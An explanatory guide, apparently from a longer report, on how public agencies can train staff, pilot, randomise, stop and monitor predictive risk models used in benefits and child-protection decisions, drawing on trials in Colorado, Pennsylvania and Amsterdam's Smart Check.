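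Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes the new duty as closer to a duty to make reasonable efforts than a duty to achieve a result. An agency could probably meet it by giving staff a reasonable course, even if some of them fail to understand it. That would not be enough for people who oversee high-risk systems, because the Act's separate duty on competence will cover them.

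A general course on AI will not do much to help a caseworker decide whether to believe a flag. She needs to know which records her office's model uses, how old they can be, and how many of its flags are likely to be false alarms. Douglas County's course left some caseworkers without this knowledge. An office could test its staff on 20 old files, ten of which the model got wrong. A caseworker who accepts every flag would score 50%, and her supervisor would know that the course hadn't been enough.

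Managers should learn to read figures for misses and false alarms separately and to ask what would make them switch the model off. Analysts should learn the law that caseworkers apply, preferably by sitting with them as they handle claims. Complaints staff should learn to recognise when several unrelated claimants have been affected by the same fault.

Training also has to match what the office rewards. EIPA's *How AI Transforms Knowledge Work in Public Service*, a post by a European training institute for public officials, argues that managers should assess staff more on the quality of their judgement and their ability to challenge AI, and less on how much they produce. This is an untested opinion, but it is hard to dispute. A caseworker who is trained to question the model but then told she closed too few files will probably focus on closing more files.

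### Juniors who never decide a case alone

Experienced caseworkers learned to recognise doubtful claims by deciding thousands themselves. A recruit who joins after the agency adopts the model may see only claims that already have a score or a draft decision, yet in ten years she may be the senior caseworker who has to notice when the model is wrong.

Ledingham and colleagues warn that cutting junior posts could erode the experience that people need to oversee AI. They cite a 2022 study by Allen and Choudhury, but that study is about how experience can make people both better at working with an algorithm and more averse to it. Other evidence is indirect. For example, Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters did well with a weak AI, and Allegheny's hotline staff did well with faulty scores. Nobody has compared those hotline staff with later recruits.

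There is better evidence that organisations are hiring fewer juniors. Ledingham and colleagues point to research in which junior employment fell after organisations adopted generative AI, mainly because they hired more slowly, though they also cite studies that found no displacement. But a fall in junior employment doesn't prove that the remaining juniors learn less, and none of this research follows new officials for several years to see whether they become worse reviewers.

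Experience without feedback may not teach much. Bail judges have plenty of practice deciding alone, but they never learn how the people they jail would have behaved. Most did worse than the algorithm they could overrule. A new caseworker who decides claims alone and never hears which decisions were wrong could gain confidence without skill. An AI that let her try each case first and then explained it well might teach her faster than an overworked supervisor.

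The risk is still worth guarding against, because the damage would appear late. Suppose an office has four senior caseworkers and one leaves each year. A junior takes four years to become senior, and half the juniors leave before then, so the office has to hire two a year. If it hires nobody for two years, it saves money at once and still has a replacement for each senior who leaves over the next four years. In the fifth and sixth years no one is ready, and the number of seniors falls from four to two. Juniors hired at that point would take another four years to become senior.

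Keeping caseworkers in practice takes much less effort than rebuilding the skill. In the larger benefits office, two new caseworkers could each decide 100 real claims a year without seeing the model's output. The office would mix flagged claims with some from its random checks, so that the caseworkers couldn't guess what the model had suggested. If each claim took them an extra hour and a senior colleague spent half an hour going over it with them, the total would be 300 hours, or just under 2% of the office's review time. The senior colleague should approve any decision against a claimant before it takes effect, because the claimant hasn't agreed to take part in training.

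## Testing the team and checking it after launch

New caseworkers decide some claims without the model, which keeps them in practice. The office can't tell from these claims whether the model helps, because new caseworkers would decide differently from experienced staff anyway. It has to compare how similar caseworkers decide similar claims with and without the model. It should do this before relying on the model and again later, because the claims and the caseworkers' habits will both change.

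### Why an accurate model may make no difference

Suppliers usually report how well a model ranks cases, often as the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen faulty claim higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is calculated only from scores and outcomes, so it does not measure how caseworkers use the scores.

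A score can help only if it changes what an official does. The number of right decisions it adds is

decisions changed for the better − decisions changed for the worse

If caseworkers change their decisions on 40 of 1,000 claims after seeing the score, 25 correctly and 15 wrongly, they make a net gain of ten correct decisions. A cruder model that led them to change only 12 decisions, 11 correctly and one wrongly, would produce the same gain.

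Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that a trial may find no effect because the tool delivers its advice badly. In that case, the office might need a better screen for showing the advice, rather than a better model.

### Running the model silently

The office can first let the model score live claims for a couple of months without showing caseworkers the results. The analyst stores each score, counts how many flags the caseworkers would have received each week, and compares that number with how many they have time to review. She also recalculates a sample of scores from the original records. In Allegheny County, database queries returned false zeros, and this check could have revealed the error before hotline staff saw any wrong scores.

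Silent running doesn't show what caseworkers will do with a score. Caseworkers also still choose which claims to investigate in the old way, so the analyst mostly learns the truth about claims they already found suspicious. She needs full investigations of a random sample of the other claims to estimate how many errors the model would have missed.

### Designing a randomised pilot

In a randomised pilot, the office decides at random where the model's scores appear. It can randomise claims, so that each caseworker sees scores for some of her files, or caseworkers, so that some always see scores and others never do. Randomising claims gives a larger sample, but a caseworker may apply what she learns from the scores to files without them.

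People also change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with this change. They define four effects, which a made-up example can illustrate. After six months, caseworkers who have never had the model decide 70% of claims correctly, while those using it for the first time get 78% right. Caseworkers who have used it throughout get 74% right with it and 66% right just after losing it.

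| Effect | Comparison | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +8 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −4 |
| Global | Long use against no use | +4 |
| Skilling | Loss of the model after long use against no use | −4 |

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. A short pilot would therefore lead the office to expect eight points when it will get four. The negative skilling effect means caseworkers have become worse at working alone, which matters when the system is down.

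To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose dividing officials into four groups: one always has the model, one never has it, one starts using it at different dates and one loses it at different dates. They show that randomising case by case gives biased results if officials gradually become more compliant, more dismissive or better at judging the advice. But their design needs many officials. The larger benefits office has ten caseworkers, so each group would have only two or three people, and several offices would have to run the trial together.

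The Dane County bail trial was even more limited because it involved a single judge. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested whether the recommendations the judge saw in earlier cases affected later decisions. They found no sign of this but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it. A judge who had already learned the tool's logic might decide cases in much the same way with or without it, so the lack of improvement that Ben-Michael and colleagues found doesn't completely rule out an effect.

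The pilot must also be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 76% to 80% in correct decisions, the office would need about 1,700 claims in each group, and about 6,900 to detect a two-point rise. Somebody has to establish the right answer for each claim without seeing the score. At two hours a claim, this would take 6,800 hours for the smaller trial, more than two-fifths of the caseworkers' annual review time. An office that can't spare that time should say in advance that its pilot can detect only large effects.

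### The Colorado child protection trial

The most informative trial in a public agency so far took place in Larimer County, Colorado, where Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested a risk score for reports of child abuse and neglect. The February 2026 version of their paper, *Better Together?*, covers 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022.

Three or four teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For each family, a team read the report aloud, and then someone, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The screen randomly showed either a score from 1 to 20 or no score. The score summarised the family's past contact with child protection and did not include the new report. Teams could ignore the score, but according to their notes, they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

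Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's own decisions. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergencies, into a harm index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4.6% of the time). Admissions for injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, although the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, or about 20 children.

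The evidence is good but less solid than it looks from the headline figures. Grimon and Mills specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them. A simple count of the visits fell by 13% (p = 0.100). They also had not planned the comparison of the worst 1%. In the January 2025 version, injuries fell by 29%. Earlier versions also reported a highly significant reduction in differences between groups of children, but that result came from an error in how a statistical command handled the data. The corrected estimates still point towards smaller differences but could be due to chance.

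Two other findings are evidence of a real effect. All six kinds of visit became less common, and the 11% of children whose scores didn't appear because the tool was temporarily unavailable had outcomes similar to the control group's.

Surprisingly, the score seems to have helped teams choose better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than uninvestigated children in the control group. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% without it. Teams with the tool also mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time slightly more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they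 could focus more on the new report. They can't rule out that any visible number would have had the same effect by reminding workers to think about the history.

Almost all of the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. No one could have predicted this from the model's AUC of 0.76.

Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to face an investigation when the tool was unavailable, but the rates were similar when it was available. The size of this change is very uncertain because the sample had only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23.

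### Estimating what the machine would have done alone

Colorado law made a machine-only group impossible. Workers must investigate some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. They must not investigate a family, even one with a high score, if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect as the law defines it.

Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the result for the machine from the control group. They ranked these children by score and assumed that the model would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams did. This sorts the children into four groups:

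| | Model would investigate | Model would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the harm that hospitals recorded | Assume the child would have done no worse without the investigation |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigation from the recorded harm | Use the harm that hospitals recorded |

The assumption in the top right favours the machine, because some of those investigations probably protected children. In the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of benefits for an investigation. Unless the benefit was implausibly large, the team with the score did slightly better than this best case for the machine, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The abstract's claim that the team would outperform automation is stronger than this estimate alone can support.

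The estimate is also for a model that was not given the new report. A language model could now process that report, so a comparison with that kind of automation might give a different result, even if the legal obstacles remained.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should have made investigation the default for the highest scores, as Allegheny County does. Among children who scored 20 and whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it. Workers free to use the score as they liked had already found most of the children such a rule would have caught.

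### What other trials in child protection add

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to a predictive risk score increased services and foster care placements for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. The county later received fewer new reports of maltreatment about the children in the group with scores, and the researchers found no evidence that racial differences grew.

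In Colorado, by contrast, high-scoring children did not receive more attention overall. Baron told StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* that a high score in Northampton was a nudge to look closely at a family, not an instruction to remove the child. But a high score meant the model predicted that the county would remove the child within two years, and supervisors who saw the score placed more of these children in foster care, so it may have helped cause the outcome it predicted.

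Fewer new reports are also weaker evidence of child safety than fewer injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might report, so reports could fall even if the child is no safer. In Colorado, new reports from the police fell by 12.5% and reports from schools rose by 7.6%, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. An agency should therefore choose an outcome that can't easily be influenced by its own staff or by the people who report suspected abuse or neglect.

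Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a less conclusive trial in Douglas County, Colorado, where caseworkers often explained away scores they disagreed with. Access to the score cut the time spent on each referral by about 5%, according to a review of research on these tools by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Grimon and Mills add that investigation rates changed somewhat, but that Covid-19 disruption and the method of random assignment left the trial too weak to detect effects on children.

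Douglas County assigned the tool to teams on particular days, so a family that was reported again could end up in the other group. If half the meetings had the tool, a family discussed at three meetings had an 87.5% chance that a team would see its score at least once, which left few families with no exposure to the tool. In the Larimer County trial, families kept their original assignment when someone reported them again.

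| | Larimer County | Northampton County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases needed scrutiny | Teams deciding whether to investigate |
| Change in decisions | Same number of investigations, apparently better chosen | More services and placements for children at highest risk | Somewhat different investigation rates; slightly shorter discussions |
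| Effect on children | Fewer hospital visits associated with harm | Fewer new reports of maltreatment | Trial too weak to tell |

Without random assignment, an agency can easily mistake an unrelated change for an effect of the tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared Allegheny County's decisions before and after it introduced its risk score. A later study by the same researchers found that the county opened 20% fewer cases among the referrals the tool covered. But openings fell by a similar proportion among another type of referral, so the tool may not have caused the drop. Another team found that openings rose as a share of investigated referrals.

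Allegheny County's review concludes that its tool improved screening and reduced racial disparities. In one study it cites, the racial gap in investigations among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 percentage points before the tool to 1.8 after. That study used unaffected referrals as a comparison, which makes it better than a simple before-and-after count, but its result still depends on the assumption that nothing else changed the gap. The review is also not independent, because the county built its own policies around the tool.

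A pilot should run for more than a few weeks, as the study by Haim and Vaithianathan shows. In that study, software displayed scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Access to the score led teams to send more of the cases they accepted down a less intrusive track, but the effects were concentrated in the first months. A trial that ended after those months would have shown a better result than the county later got.

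### When to stop

Before the pilot, the accountable official should write down what would make her end it, because people who have spent two years on a model will find reasons to continue. A useful rule states the measure, the limit, who can stop the model, and what happens to people it has already affected. In the benefits office, for example, she might suspend flags if blind checks show that caseworkers confirm more than 15% of false alarms, and reopen the decisions made against claimants since the last satisfactory check.

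The office should switch the system off at once, without waiting for a statistical test, if the model receives the wrong records or an agent stops a payment it had no authority to stop. Smaller differences do need a test, but repeating the test as data accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who tests ten times at the usual 5% threshold has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one "significant" difference when none exists. Using a threshold of about 1% for each test brings the overall chance back to 5%. The head of the office may still want to stop for suspected harm on weaker evidence than she would require to expand the model's use, since a needless pause harms claimants less than a harmful system does.

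Amsterdam ran one of the few public tests that ended with a city abandoning its model. In 2019 it began designing the model, Smart Check, to replace the caseworkers who chose which welfare applications to send to investigators. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

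The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and earlier benefit claims. It did not use gender, nationality or age. When the city tested it in May 2022, it was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. Their bias was the opposite of the model's, and they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Without this comparison, the city could have shown that the model was biased, but not whether using it would make matters worse. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam had never tested whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and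 that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

Amsterdam's analysts then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to faulty applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. For example, if 40 of a group's 100 applications are faulty and each faulty one counts as three-quarters of an application, the group's faulty share in the training data falls from 40% to 33% (30 out of 90). On the test data, this made Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

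Despite the correction, some biases remained in the live pilot with real applicants, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Pulitzer Center. The City of Amsterdam had described the pilot in its public algorithm register as a way to determine whether the new method was better for residents, and the project's manager had wanted to find out whether it worked, not to keep it regardless of the result. The pilot therefore served its purpose, although the city had already spent years on the model.

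The pilot could not have settled every objection. In March 2022, an advisory council that included benefit recipients had called for an end to the project because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and it considered the model disproportionate. A fairer and more accurate model might have passed the pilot without addressing the council's objections.

### Errors that nobody looks for

Smart Check learned from applicants whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, so its data included little information about everyone else. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which an agency learns the right answer only for cases that earlier decisions selected for examination.

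In the larger benefits office, the model leaves 92,250 claims unflagged, and 2,000 of them contain an error. If nobody checks the unflagged claims, the office records only the 3,000 errors found in flagged claims. A manager could conclude that the model catches every error, when it catches 60%.

A random audit can correct this. If senior investigators fully examine 1,000 unflagged claims, they will find about 22 with an error. Across all 92,250 unflagged claims, that rate suggests about 2,000 missed errors, with a plausible range of roughly 1,200 to 2,800. The office can then estimate that the model catches between 52% and 71% of errors. This range is wide, but it rules out the manager's conclusion.

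The audit takes 2,000 hours, an eighth of the year's review time. The office has time left for only 250 random checks, which would find about five errors and put the estimated total between roughly 600 and 4,200. It could raise the threshold a little to free time for the rest of the audit, or combine four years of checks if neither the model nor the claims have changed much.

The sample of unflagged claims has to be random. If investigators pick the ones that look odd to them, they will find more errors per hour, but nobody can use the result to estimate the errors in all unflagged claims. Even a full investigation may miss some errors, such as undeclared cash earnings that leave no record, so the audit gives a minimum estimate of the errors.

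An agency can more easily audit the cases it passed over when the check does little harm to people. A city can inspect restaurants at random, but randomly investigating families that nobody suspects is hard to justify. That is why the hospital records in Colorado were so useful, because they covered children whether or not anyone had investigated them.

### How people and models teach each other mistakes

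Selective labels do more damage when the analyst uses them to train the next version of the model. Suppose the model flags 400 claims from seasonal workers, of which 100 are faulty. Caseworkers confirm all 100 and wrongly confirm 30% of the other 300, for a total of 190. If the analyst treats each confirmation as a real error, the new model will estimate the risk for such claims at about 48%, although the true figure is 25%.

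Caseworkers now see higher scores for seasonal workers and are more willing to believe them. If they wrongly confirm half of the false alarms, the next version of the model will learn a risk of about 63%. The claims haven't changed, but higher scores make caseworkers more likely to confirm false alarms, and those confirmations raise the model's later scores.

The 2021 proposal from organisation design helps to locate the fault. It sorts learning arrangements by whether each member gets feedback on its own output or only on the joint result, and by whether either can learn from what the other did. In the benefits office, the four combinations might look like this:

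| | Neither learns from the other's decisions | One or both learn from the other's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate feedback** | Blind investigations show the analyst where the model was wrong and the caseworker where she was wrong | Caseworkers see scores and the model trains on their decisions, but blind investigations correct both |
| **Feedback only on the final decision** | A claimant wins an appeal, and nobody can tell whether the flag or the review was at fault | Caseworkers see scores, the model trains on their decisions, and only successful appeals correct either |

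The seasonal workers' claims belong in the bottom right. When a wrongly refused claimant doesn't appeal, the refusal looks like a success, so both the model and the caseworker learn from it as if it were correct. To move to the top right, the office needs enough investigations by people who haven't seen the score or the first decision, and separate records of the model's output and the caseworker's conclusion. It doesn't have to hide the scores or stop learning from experienced staff.

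Even when team members don't exchange views, whoever goes first affects what the other can learn. The proposal gives the example of two loan officers working in sequence, where the second can learn only from the applications that the first passes on. A caseworker who sees only flagged claims will come to think that all errors look like the ones the model finds. She will never see the claim of the man who hid a second job, because the model scored it 0.09. Including randomly selected claims in her workload helps both her and the analyst.

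The analyst should therefore train new versions on fully investigated claims, including some chosen at random, and leave out confirmations that nobody has checked. This gives her fewer examples, but the unchecked confirmations would help only if the caseworkers' mistakes were small or spread evenly over all kinds of claim, which she can't know without the investigations.

### What to watch once the model is in use

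Audit results are the best evidence after launch, but they arrive slowly. The office also needs quicker signals, each of which can mislead.

Counting appeals takes an office little effort because claimants file them. But many people with a good case never appeal. If careless caseworkers wrongly decide against 1,425 claimants and one in ten appeals, the office receives about 143 justified appeals. If careful caseworkers wrongly decide against 238 claimants and half of them appeal, it receives 119. The totals are close, although the careless caseworkers wronged about six times as many people. The office can learn more from the reasons appeals succeed than from the number that do, especially when several point to the same fault.

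Drift is a change over time in the claims or in how well the model's data predict errors. The larger office should expect about 149 flags a week, normally varying by around 25 either way. If there are 200 flags in a week, the analyst should check the incoming data before anyone blames the claimants. The analyst should also track how often each field is empty or zero and whether about 30% of the claims that score around 0.30 turn out to be faulty. The number of flags may stay the same while people find ways to misstate income that the model doesn't detect, which only the random audit would reveal.

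Amsterdam found that differences between groups need their own checks after launch. The office should compare, across groups, how often the model flags sound claims, how often caseworkers wrongly confirm those flags, and how many errors go unflagged. If the usual rate of false alarms is 5%, 70 false alarms among 1,000 sound claims from one group are unlikely to be due to chance, but 7 among 100 could easily be. For small groups, the office may have to combine several months of data or read the files one by one.

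| Signal | What should prompt action | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of unflagged claims | More errors than in the last audit, beyond the margin of chance | Errors that a full investigation can't find |
| Blind check of decisions on flagged claims | Wrong confirmations above the limit set before launch | The model's misses |
| Appeals and complaints | Several successful appeals with the same cause | Harm to people who don't appeal |
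| Drift | A sudden change in flags, missing data or calibration | New kinds of error that leave the flags unchanged |
| Differences between groups | A gap too large for chance, or one that keeps returning | Reliable rates for very small groups |

None of these signals shows whether the caseworkers still decide better with the model than without it. To measure this, the office could keep hiding the score for a random 5% of the flagged claims that caseworkers review, mixing them with unflagged claims so that caseworkers can't tell which were flagged. That is about 390 flagged claims a year, enough to detect a drop in the benefit of five points or more, but not a drop of two. When the Colorado trial ended, every newly reported family became eligible for a score, which left no comparison group without scores for measuring whether the benefit lasted.

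A new version of the model, a different threshold or a redesigned screen can change how caseworkers respond, so the results of the earlier trial may no longer apply. The office should first run the new version alongside the old one without showing caseworkers its output, then use it on a random share of cases before adopting it fully. If a supplier updates the model without notice, the analyst can't do either, and she may unknowingly compare this month's audit with results from the previous model.
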